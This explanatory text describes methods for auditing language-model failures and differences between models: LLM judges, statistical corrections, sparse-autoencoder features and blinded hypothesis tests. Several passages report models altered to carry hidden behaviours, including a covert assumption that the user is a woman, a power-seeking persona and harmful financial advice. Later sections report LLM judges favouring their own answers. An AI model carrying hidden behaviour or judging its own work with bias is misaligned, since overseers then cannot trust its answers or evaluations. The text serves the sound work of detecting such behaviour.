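The company can't read 10,000 answers, so it has a language model compare each one with the handbook. Suppose this judge catches 95% of invented policies and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers. The rarer the failure, the smaller the share of flags that are right. If a better bot invents a policy in only 1% of its 10,000 answers, the judge will catch 95 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 sound answers, so only 95 of its 293 flags, or 32%, will be right. For the company's own bot, which has a 6% failure rate, 75% of flags will be right.

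Judges wrongly flag some kinds of answer more often than others, which does more harm than random errors would. Suppose the judge's copy of the handbook lacks the page on holiday returns, the subject of a tenth of all questions. It wrongly flags 10% of sound answers on that subject and 1.1% of the others, for an average of 2%. Even if the better bot is equally reliable on every subject, the judge will flag about 11% of its answers on holiday returns and 2% of the rest. A proposer will write that the bot invents policies about holiday returns. That hypothesis will then pass a test on unseen answers, because the same judge labels those too.

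Errors like this are common in practice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Compared with human labels, even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one. Today's models probably do better, but even accurate models led to wrong conclusions, especially when a result was close to the significance cut-off. A researcher could also cheat by trying different models and a few wordings of the instructions, which could have produced a "significant" result for 94.4% of the false hypotheses. An auditor should therefore settle on a judge and its instructions before looking at any patterns.

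### Correcting the labels

People can correct for a judge's errors by labelling some of the answers themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that, written for failures, is

failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the better bot, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate. But when failures are rare, the result is sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same number of flags would imply a failure rate below 0.5%.

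This formula corrects the overall rate, but a hypothesis is usually about the gap between two rates. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that the error in the measured gap equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups, so a judge can be very accurate overall and still get the gap wrong. They correct this by hand-labeling a random subsample, estimating the average error in each group and subtracting the difference from the measured gap. The table applies this correction to the company's validation set, assuming that most of the judge's false flags are on refund questions.

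| | Refund questions | Other questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 16.0% | 3.4% | 12.6 |
| Judge's average error | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6 |
| Corrected failure rate | 12.0% | 3.0% | 9.0 |

Ludwig and colleagues tried this on samples of 5,000 bills from the US Congress, with human labels for 250 of them. The correction removed nearly all the bias whichever model and instructions they used, and it gave more precise estimates than the 250 human labels alone. In the support-bot example, 250 answers would include only about 15 invented policies, so the company would need to label more. If staff label 600 of the 3,000 validation answers, the corrected gap of 9 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 5 from the hand labels alone.

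The subsample has to be random because staff who check only flagged answers will never see the failures that the judge missed. They can still check flagged answers more often if they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Metric Match* (2026) describes this kind of weighted sampling as a way to get more accurate results from the same number of labels.

However, Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A correction for one target model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Sharing a correction between models can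 even produce high confidence that the worse one is better, so a company that updates its bot needs new hand labels.

Human labels also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured error rates then reflect disagreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. For example, staff who remember last year's refund policy could easily mark a correct answer as invented.

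### Predicting failures before explaining them

Once it has usable labels, the company can check whether anything about a prompt predicts failure, much as the economists checked that mug shots predicted judges' decisions. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) turns this check into a general test of whether two groups differ. If they don't, a classifier trained to tell them apart should do no better than chance on unseen examples. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) adapts this test to small collections of documents.

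Here the two groups are the prompts that led to invented policies and the prompts that didn't. The company wants a hypothesis that people can apply before the bot answers, so it trains a predictor on the discovery set using only the customer's question. The predictor then scores the validation questions. With 180 failures among 3,000 questions, a useless predictor would get an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 95% of the time, or a somewhat wider range if many of the questions are related. If the company's predictor gets 0.80, there is clearly a pattern to look for, but the company should repeat the calculation on the hand-labelled answers in case the predictor has learned the judge's systematic errors.

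If the AUC had been 0.52, asking a proposer for an explanation would have made little sense, though the failures might still have followed a pattern that would take more data or a different predictor to find. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from a model's internal activity before the model writes anything, and finds that what is difficult for the model differs systematically from what people find difficult.

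A good score can also have a simple explanation. Shi and Assunção studied predictors that read the first steps of a coding agent's work and warn that the attempt is going wrong. These predictors had an AUC of about 0.62 after 20 steps. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model, reading the agent's work added nothing measurable. The company should likewise test how well something simple, such as the length of the question, predicts failures. If length alone gives an AUC of 0.79, the predictor is detecting little besides length.

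The predictor's score is also a yardstick for any sentence that someone writes later. The refund rule has an AUC of 0.68, which looks mediocre. But if refunds were the only thing that mattered, no predictor could expect to do better, because which refund questions went wrong would be pure luck. The predictor's 0.80 shows that something else matters too. Using AUC in Liang's completeness formula, the refund rule covers

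(0.68 − 0.5) / (0.80 − 0.5) = 60%

of the distance from guessing to the predictor. The true share may be lower, since a better predictor might reach 0.85. If a sentence ever scored higher than the predictor, the company should conclude that its predictor was weak, not that the sentence explained everything.

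## Turning a pattern into a sentence

The support-bot company now knows that its customers' questions predict when the bot will invent a policy, and that refunds are only part of the reason. It still needs sentences that describe the rest. A proposer can read good and bad answers and describe how they differ. A sparse autoencoder can break each text into features, but the company must then name the ones associated with failure. An agent can also ask the bot new questions and revise its hypothesis based on the answers.

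### Reading two groups of answers

The simplest method is to give a language model 20 questions on which the bot failed and 20 on which it didn't, and ask what distinguishes them. The early examples cited by Pope and colleagues include two papers by Zhong and colleagues, from 2022 and 2023, which generated descriptions of how two collections of text differ and scored each description by how well it distinguished them. In 2024 Yang and colleagues proposed Report Cards, written descriptions of a model meant to supplement its numerical scores. A year later VibeCheck, by Dunlap and colleagues, looked for the "vibes" that distinguish one model's answers from another's. Pope and colleagues object that neither Report Cards nor VibeCheck controlled the prompts tightly enough to show whether a difference came from the models, or tested its findings rigorously. They designed their own pipeline to do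 both.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a recent version that can cover a thousand prompts. A language model reads each prompt with both models' answers and notes how they differ. A program groups notes with similar meanings, and a language model summarizes each group in one sentence. The sentence attributes the behavior to whichever model most of the group's notes attribute it to. Each pair of answers requires a paid call to the language model, so the cost grows with the number of answers.

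The support-bot company has only one bot, so it would have to pair each failure with a similar question that the bot answered well. To find a pattern other than refunds, it should make sure that both questions in a pair ask for money back or that neither does. Ludwig and Mullainathan similarly matched defendants on grooming to find a second feature.

A proposer given only a few examples will miss rare patterns. Suppose gift cards come up in 5% of the questions the bot fails on and in 1% of the others. A sample of 20 failures and 20 sound answers would typically contain one gift-card question among the failures and none among the sound answers, which could easily be chance. The pattern would be clear in the whole discovery set, where gift cards would come up in 15 of the 300 failures and 47 of the 4,700 sound answers.

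Showing the model more text at once doesn't reliably solve this. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as emojis in Croatian text, among 990 ordinary ones. Ten times, they shuffled the texts and asked a language model to find unexpected correlations. It found the planted ones in some orders and missed them in others.

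Proposers also tend to restate the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, 2025) ran HypoGeniC, an existing method of this type, on restaurant reviews. Its sentences predicted star ratings very well, but one of the best predictors was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is more or less what a low rating means. A sentence that sounds informative may also come from the proposer's general knowledge, since GPT-4o's hypotheses in Liu and colleagues' study were about as accurate when it saw no examples as when it saw some.

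### Building the features first

Movva and colleagues' own method, HypotheSAEs, leaves the language model out until the end. It starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but a person can't interpret any single number. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses the embedding *e* as a list of feature scores *z*, and tries to rebuild the embedding from those scores:

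*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*e* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>))

*ê* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Training sets the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that the rebuilt embedding *ê* is as close as possible to *e*. TopK keeps only the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features for each text, it rebuilds embeddings most accurately when its features represent things many texts have in common. For the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues used 1,024 features, with at most 32 active in any review. A smaller autoencoder might have one feature for any mention of price, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices.

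The autoencoder never sees the labels, so the support-bot company could train it on any number of old customer questions that nobody has judged. Labels come in at the next step, a regression that predicts the label *y* from the scores with a penalty on the size of the coefficients *β*. Over *N* texts, it minimizes

(1/*N*) × Σ(*y* − *zβ*)² + *λ* × Σ|*β*|

The penalty, known as the lasso, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues adjust *λ* until the desired number remain, usually 20. (For yes-or-no labels such as failures, they use the logistic version.)

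GPT-4o then names each of the 20 features. It reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it only weakly, and writes down a concept that the first ten share and the others lack. It does this three times, and a cheaper model checks which of 200 texts fit each of the three names. The feature gets the name with the highest F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature) with recall (the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name). Finally, the cheaper model checks which held-out texts fit each chosen name, and a regression tests which names predict the label after controlling for the others.

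The model that writes the names doesn't need information about which texts failed. The regression has already chosen the feature, so the model only has to describe what some texts have in common. If the model had the failure information, it could base the name on general assumptions about why support bots fail instead of on the texts.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with HypoGeniC, NLParam, and BERTopic on three tasks: predicting which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and whether a speech in Congress came from a Republican or a Democrat. NLParam trains a network to predict the label and has a language model name the network's units. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per task.

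| Method | Hypotheses that passed, out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Reviews (*R*²) | Speeches (AUC) | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs produces many more distinct hypotheses than the other methods, but they predict only slightly better. The comparison with HypoGeniC is a bit unfair, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. HypotheSAEs' advantage in compute is more convincing, because one pass through the autoencoder scores a text on every feature, while NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to apply each candidate sentence to every training text.

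Individually, the headline hypotheses were weak. Even the best, such as the hypothesis that readers click more on headlines about surprise, had an AUC of only 0.58. Some hypotheses about speeches predicted well, but for uninteresting reasons. Republicans were more likely to say "I ask unanimous consent", probably because they controlled both chambers in those years and ran the daily business. An auditor should expect similar findings, for example that a bot fails more often on questions submitted through a particular web form.

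Movva and colleagues also tested whether the method could find patterns they had planted. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then used the method to generate five hypotheses. Two matched a topic exactly and the other three were close. One of these three was about New York State highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast, and another was about historical battles when the topic covered only those since 1800.

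### What gets lost between feature and name

Those near misses matter because people will use the name, not the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power a bad name can lose. For the support bot, let *S* be the difference in failure rates between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Then

*S*(name) ≥ *S*(feature) − *δ*

where *δ* is 1 minus the lower of precision and recall, divided by the share of texts that lack the property (the smaller share, if feature and name differ).

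Suppose a feature activates on a third of all questions, and the bot fails on 12% of those and 3% of the rest, as with refunds. The feature's gap is 9 points. If the name has a precision and recall of 97%, *δ* is 0.03 / 0.667, or 4.5 points, so the name's gap must be at least 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 points. At 94%, *δ* is 9 points, and the formula no longer guarantees any gap. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which the mismatches fall on the questions that reduce the gap most. If the mismatches are unrelated to failure, a name with 94% precision and recall still has a gap of about 8.2 points. Failures are usually rare, which makes gaps small and the guarantee weak, so the company has to test the name itself.

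The choice of name can make a big difference. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten names for each of 20 features in the restaurant reviews. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the 20 best names explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the 20 worst. One feature's best name, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10% of the variation on its own. The same feature's worst name, about restaurants trying to respond to a complaint, explained almost none.

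Even a good name loses some information, because a feature can be weakly or strongly active while a name either fits or doesn't. There may also be no short phrase for what a feature responds to, or the checker may misapply a good one. Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive power remained after each step. For headlines, the biggest loss came from replacing the embeddings with the autoencoder's features. For reviews, it came from naming. For speeches, naming lost no predictive power, and the only loss came from keeping just 20 of 4,096 features, so there were probably more hypotheses to find.

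*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common alternative to F1 for scoring a name, which is to compare the feature's true activations with activations simulated from the description alone. Movva and colleagues tried a related score and found that it picked names about as well as F1.

### Model answers and human preferences

The method needs only text, so it works on model answers as well as headlines and speeches. Jiang and colleagues feed answers from any model into a "reader", Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 already named features become active. To compare two models, they subtract each feature's frequency in one model's answers from its frequency in the other's. They rename the 200 features with the largest differences, because the existing names are often poor. A language model then summarizes the renamed features in at most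 ten hypotheses.

In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other leading models, the top finding was that Grok-4 more often pointed out ambiguities in the question (by 20 percentage points) and invited the user to continue (by 46 points). Asking a language model to read the answers directly cost two to eight times as much as comparing the answers' features. The saving was largest when many models were compared, because the features can be reused, while a language model has to read the answers again for every comparison.

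For failures, *y* can be the judge's label, as in the regression above. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a more hands-on visual tool for exploring how features relate to a text classifier's errors. The company can also add the refund rule to the regression as a control, so that the remaining features have to explain failures that the rule doesn't. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) develops this idea for patterns that differ between groups. For example, if angry wording makes the bot invent more policies about refunds but fewer about delivery, the two effects could cancel out and an ordinary regression would drop the feature.

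The method can also suggest where a failure comes from. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, without knowing what drives the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tried to compress such choices into written principles. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trained small autoencoders on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, with 32 features per dataset and about four active in each pair. It tested how well the features predicted people's choices, using a measure equivalent to Liang's completeness. Across seven datasets, the features achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing, and 67% of the improvement achieved by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people will choose.

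Some of the preferences were unwelcome. In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points after the researchers accounted for length. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred answers that didn't go along with violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the resulting model scored 37% better on a safety benchmark, with no loss in general performance. They warn that the names they give features are incomplete descriptions, and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values before relying on a name.

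### The case for features as a discovery tool

Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed reputation since 2025, when two large evaluations found that simpler methods did at least as well. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review both in *Position*. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's internal activity directly. In the other, Wu and colleagues tried to detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including asking a language model, did better than autoencoders. Prompting also worked better for making a model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

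Peng and colleagues reply that in all of these tasks the researcher already knew the concept. If the company suspects that refunds are the problem, it should ask a language model to mark the refund questions, and an autoencoder would only add errors. But if nobody at the company has thought of gift cards, nobody will ask the model to mark questions about them. An autoencoder supplies a long list of specific concepts, and it is then easy to pick out the ones that correlate with failure.

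They also argue that discovery can tolerate unreliable features. Once the feature has a name, a checker can apply the name to every question and the company can discard the feature. If the feature was active on only half of the gift-card questions, the checker will still mark all of them. If the name doesn't predict failure, the test will show it. This is a good answer to worries about false hypotheses, but not about missing ones. If no feature corresponds to gift cards, no later step will reveal the gap.

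The evidence for the position is also narrower than the argument. It rests mainly on two successes. One is HypotheSAEs, which is by the same five authors. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues used closely related methods to show that a language model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. That is a real discovery about an unknown concept, but it concerns a model's internal workings and provides little evidence about whether features find failure modes better than a good proposer does.

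### Features that change between training runs

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, point out that this makes results hard to reproduce and raises doubts about whether the features reflect anything real. They tested several kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. A common kind recovered the true features almost perfectly when there were 3,072 of them, with an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1, but the similarity fell to 0.18 when there were 12,288. In these experiments, runs that agreed with each other had usually found the true features, so disagreement between runs is a sign that they may have missed them.

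Choi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which computes all of a text's scores in one quick step. Their alternative finds the best scores for each text separately, which takes more computation. On real vision and language models, its features were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six existing methods, and its scores were 35.9% more consistent.

A more optimistic account is that autoencoders disagree mostly about the less common concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and proves that under certain conditions an autoencoder of limited size will find the most common ones in its training data. Larger autoencoders should then keep those features and add rarer ones. In the paper's experiments, about 70% of the features in an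 autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one, up to a size of 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. These tests varied the size and the data but not the random start, so they don't fully answer the objection. Even the best figures leave many features without a match.

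If the theory is right, the company can expect any reasonable autoencoder to have a feature for refunds, but not necessarily one for gift cards. If a sentence about gift cards passes its tests, the fact that another run would have missed it doesn't make it less true. But a company that trains only one autoencoder can't treat its list of hypotheses as complete. If each run had a 60% chance of including a gift-card feature, and the runs were independent, three runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time. So it makes sense to pool several runs, though this produces more hypotheses to test.

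### Letting an agent question the model

Reading and feature methods depend on answers that already exist, but an agent can collect its own. It needs access to the target model, a judge and a starting point, such as a complaint or a hypothesis. It writes prompts that should cause the failure if its guess is right, along with similar prompts that shouldn't, and compares the results. Then it revises the guess and tries again. The output is a sentence with a record of the experiments behind it. Every round requires new answers and new judgments, so the amount of work depends on how many guesses the agent tries and how rare the failure is.

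Jiang and colleagues did something like this by hand. In 10,000 examples from the data used to train the model Tulu 3, they noticed that math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with features for "hope" in the reply. When they read the examples, they found math answers that ended with "I hope it is correct". They listed five properties of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, then tested the model on new prompts that varied these properties. Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some coding problems of this kind also triggered it, so "Tulu 3 does this on math problems" would have been wrong. The researchers could only learn this by writing prompts that weren't in the data.

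An agent that tries only a few prompts per guess will often be misled by chance. If it sends the support bot only five refund questions, it will see no failures about half the time and may drop the right guess. If it also tests ten wrong guesses, with five questions each, on subjects where the bot fails 3% of the time, there is a 78% chance that it will see at least one failure, which it may take as confirmation. With 100 questions per guess, it would see about 12 failures on refunds and about 3 on each of the other subjects, which would give it much better grounds for choosing.

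The agent's prompts may also differ from what customers write, for the same reasons that made hard prompts a poor basis for forecasting in Williams and colleagues' study. A sentence found this way can be true of the agent's questions but rarely matter in real use. The company should test the sentence on questions from its own traffic, if there are enough of the right kind.

### Choosing a route

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* directly compares the reading method with the feature method on three pairs of models. The two methods produced hypotheses that were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who found that features revealed larger differences than language models did. The later comparison used an improved reading method, which probably explains part of the discrepancy, and it also used a different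 measure. Jiang and colleagues scored a hypothesis by the difference in how often two models show the behavior, which mixes how often the hypothesis applies with how accurate it is when it does. A hypothesis that applies to 3.4% of answer pairs and always picks the right model gets 3.4 points, but so does one that applies to every pair and picks the right model 51.7% of the time.

The methods differed in the kind of sentence they produced. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. The reading method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature method produced one about more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up a table. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the reading method showed that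 the model's answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 496.

Reading is therefore a good default when there are a few hundred to a few thousand answers and the company wants a sentence people can use immediately. Features make more sense when there are tens of thousands of texts, when the pattern may be rare or lie in small details of wording, or when the company will compare many models. They are also worth trying if the proposer keeps returning obvious ideas.

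Neither method can find a behavior that the collected answers don't show. One model in the third pair was trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this because few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. An agent could write prompts that are, such as requests for clothing advice. But the behavior was rare and inconsistent even on suitable prompts, so finding it might require access to the model's internal activity.

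The support-bot company has 5,000 labelled questions in its discovery set and already knows about refunds. It should start with features and use the refund rule as a control. If a gift-card feature turns up, a proposer can read the questions that activate it and suggest clearer wording. "Gift cards" might still mean buying one, losing one or getting a refund to one, so an agent can ask the bot about each separately.

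## Testing a hypothesis on answers it was not drawn from

Suppose the company's search also suggests that the bot invents policies more often when the customer mentions a deadline. The company found this pattern by searching the discovery set for anything that correlated with failure, so it needs the 3,000 validation questions to check whether the pattern is a coincidence.

### Counting the deadline failures

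The checker marks whether each validation question mentions a deadline, and the company puts these marks beside the failure labels.

| Validation questions | Invented policy | Sound answer | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | 63 | 387 | 450 | 14.0% |
| Doesn't mention one | 117 | 2,433 | 2,550 | 4.6% |

The difference is 9.4 percentage points. If deadlines had nothing to do with failure, both groups would share the overall failure rate of 6%, and luck alone would make the measured gap vary with a standard error of

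√(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/450 + 1/2,550)) = 0.0121

or about 1.2 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a *z* of about 7.8. Luck produces a *z* above 1.64 one time in 20, and a *z* of 7.8 less than once in a trillion. The true gap probably lies between 6 and 13 points.

This calculation treats the questions as unrelated and the labels as correct. If many questions resemble each other, so that the 3,000 carry only as much information as 750 unrelated ones, *z* falls by half to 3.9, which is still strong evidence. Wrong labels are a bigger danger, because a judge that wrongly flags answers about deadlines could produce the whole gap.

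The sentence could also be true only because of the refund rule, since customers who want a refund often mention the last day for returns. About 1,000 of the validation questions ask for a refund, and the bot fails on 12% of those. If all 450 deadline questions were among them, that rate would account for about 54 of the 63 failures. The company can check this without collecting new answers by comparing questions with and without deadlines, first among the refund questions and then among the rest.

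### Why a threefold risk can have a weak AUC

The bot fails three times as often when the customer mentions a deadline, but the deadline rule's AUC is only about 0.61. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is

0.5 + (share of failures that fit the rule − share of sound answers that fit it) / 2

Here 63 of the 180 failures (35%) mention a deadline, as do 387 of the 2,820 sound answers (13.7%). The result is 0.5 + (0.35 − 0.137) / 2 = 0.61.

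The rule is weak because it can't rank most pairs of one failure and one sound answer drawn at random. In 61% of such pairs, both questions mention a deadline or neither does. In 30%, only the failure's question mentions one, so the rule ranks the pair correctly. In 9%, only the sound answer's question does, so the rule ranks the pair incorrectly. Most failures happen without any deadline, which the threefold risk doesn't reflect.

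Medical researchers know this problem. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* measures risk with the odds ratio, which divides the odds of disease among people with a genetic marker by the odds among people without it. A marker that detects 80% of cases and has an odds ratio of 10 would also mislabel about 29% of healthy people, for an AUC of 0.76. If the odds ratio were 50, the AUC would still be only 0.86. Both odds ratios are well above the 3.4 for deadlines.

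Which figure matters depends on what the company wants to do. If it sent every deadline question to a human, staff would handle 15% of the traffic and prevent 35% of the invented policies. That might be worthwhile, but the company would still need to deal with the other 65%.

AUC especially penalizes rules that rarely apply. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the hypothesis about harmful advice from the model trained on risky financial advice applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs of unseen answers, but it identified the right model every time. Guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts.

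### Keeping the checker blind

It isn't obvious whether "I'm flying soon, can I still change my order?" mentions a deadline. A checker that knows which answers failed may count borderline questions like this one as mentioning a deadline only when the bot failed on them.

Very few such decisions can create a false result. Suppose deadlines made no difference, so that the bot failed on 27 of the 450 deadline questions and 153 of the other 2,550, or 6% of each group. If the checker moved 20 borderline failures into the deadline group, the failure rates would become 10.0% and 5.3%, and *z* would be 4.0. The checker should therefore see only the question.

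To test a hypothesis about how two models differ, the checker has to read their answers, and blinding means hiding which model wrote each one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models score selections of story constraints, which don't reveal writing style. Without labels, the models didn't favor their own selections. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of their true source.

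Hiding the models' names helps less when a model can be recognized by its writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked medical answers without seeing names and placed their own answers about 1.2 positions too high. Showing the names changed this by less than a tenth of a position. An auditor can test for such recognition by giving the checker, in place of the hypothesis, a sentence that has nothing to do with either model. If the checker can still tell the two models' answers apart, its success with the real hypothesis is not good evidence for that hypothesis.

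### A blinded test for two models

Pope and colleagues built a pipeline around blinded testing. It compares a base model with an altered version of the same model in five steps.

1. Sort the prompts into groups on similar subjects, called contexts. Their bank of statements about personality and values already had 135 categories. For their other two banks, a program grouped prompts with similar meanings.
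2. Have both models answer every prompt under the same settings.
3. Split the prompts in each context into two parts. Show the proposer, GPT-5, about 20 answers from each model from the first part, and have it write a hypothesis about how the models differ.
4. Show the checker, a cheaper model called Qwen3-Next, the hypothesis and a single prompt and answer from the second part. The checker scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the base model, without knowing which model wrote it. Repeat this with equal numbers of answers from each model.
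5. Test whether the base model's answers score higher, and correct for the number of hypotheses.

Grouping the prompts encourages the proposer to describe a pattern that recurs across a subject rather than an oddity of one prompt. Writing and testing a hypothesis cost about 9 cents on average.

The Mann–Whitney test in the last step checks whether the base model's answers outscore the altered model's more often than chance would explain, that is, whether the AUC is reliably above 0.5. The test is one-sided, so a hypothesis that describes a real difference but mixes up the two models will fail. Pope and colleagues saw this happen with some hypotheses about common misconceptions.

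With *N* scored answers, half from each model, the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(3*N*) if there is no difference. For a single hypothesis tested at the usual 0.05 level, the AUC therefore has to reach about 0.59 with 120 answers, but only 0.55 with 400. Correcting for many hypotheses, which the next section explains, raises both figures. With enough answers, even a very slight difference will pass. The researchers used 120 answers per hypothesis for the alteration they expected to be largest and 400 for the subtlest, so passing required a larger difference in the first case than in the second.

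### Passing the test with the wrong description

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds known differences by planting some. They took two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and instructed one to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each. The prompts asked whether the model would say various things, on 36 subjects, one for each persona. When the prompts were on the planted persona's own subject, the hypothesis named the persona more than 99% of the time. This made the task too easy, so the main results use the other 35 subjects.

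On average, 98.8% of these contexts produced a hypothesis that passed. The mean AUC was 0.94 on unseen prompts from the context that had produced the hypothesis and 0.88 on prompts from other contexts. Despite these high scores, only 65% of the contexts produced a hypothesis that named the planted persona. In about a third of the contexts, the hypothesis passed but described something else.

Hypotheses that didn't name the persona were hard to spot from their scores. Their mean AUC in their own context was 0.90, high enough to satisfy an auditor, compared with 0.96 for hypotheses that did name it. Most of the hypotheses that didn't name the persona described a related but vaguer trait.

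The 65% is approximate, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether each hypothesis named the persona. Two of the researchers also judged 60 of the hypotheses. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, and one agreed with Gemini 83% of the time and the other 77%. People can reasonably disagree about whether a description is close enough.

Some of the misses also had causes other than the proposer. Only 10% of contexts revealed the persona that opposed LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid playing the part. A hypothesis that describes what the model did instead may be accurate about its answers and still count as a miss. Other personas, such as a supporter of gun rights, were hard to find because they showed up mainly in answers on related subjects. It is therefore harder for an auditor to find out what someone did to a model than to find out how its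 answers changed.

The same thing happened in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* with the model trained to assume that the user was a woman. The hypotheses missed the assumption but described real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. One hypothesis was that the trained model made up more facts. It applied to 26.5% of the unseen pairs and identified the right model in 72% of those. An auditor who stopped there would have concluded that the training had made the model somewhat worse, without learning what the training was for.

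Long hypotheses are a particular problem because they can pass when only one part is accurate. For example, one hypothesis was that a model trained on another model's reasoning analyzed prompts step by step, stated its ethical limits and emphasized transparency, while the base model told stories and sometimes endorsed harmful statements. A checker could do well by looking only for step-by-step reasoning, which would leave the other claims untested. Pope and colleagues therefore don't treat every clause of a validated hypothesis as true. *Would this change your answer?* similarly counts only the measured results of experiments as ground truth, not explanations written by a model.

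The company should split a long hypothesis and test each part. If a proposer writes that the bot invents policies when an anxious customer mentions a deadline for a refund, the company should test anxiety, deadlines and refunds separately. It should also retest any hypothesis it shortens, because editing can change how well the hypothesis predicts the behavior. When Pope and colleagues condensed a hypothesis about narcissism, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, while condensing one about LGBTQ rights raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.75.

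### Three real alterations

Pope and colleagues then applied the pipeline to three models altered for practical purposes. The first was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the second had ten edited facts, and the third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Alteration | Prompt bank | Hypotheses tested | Passed | AUC, same context | AUC, other contexts |
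|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Personality and values | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
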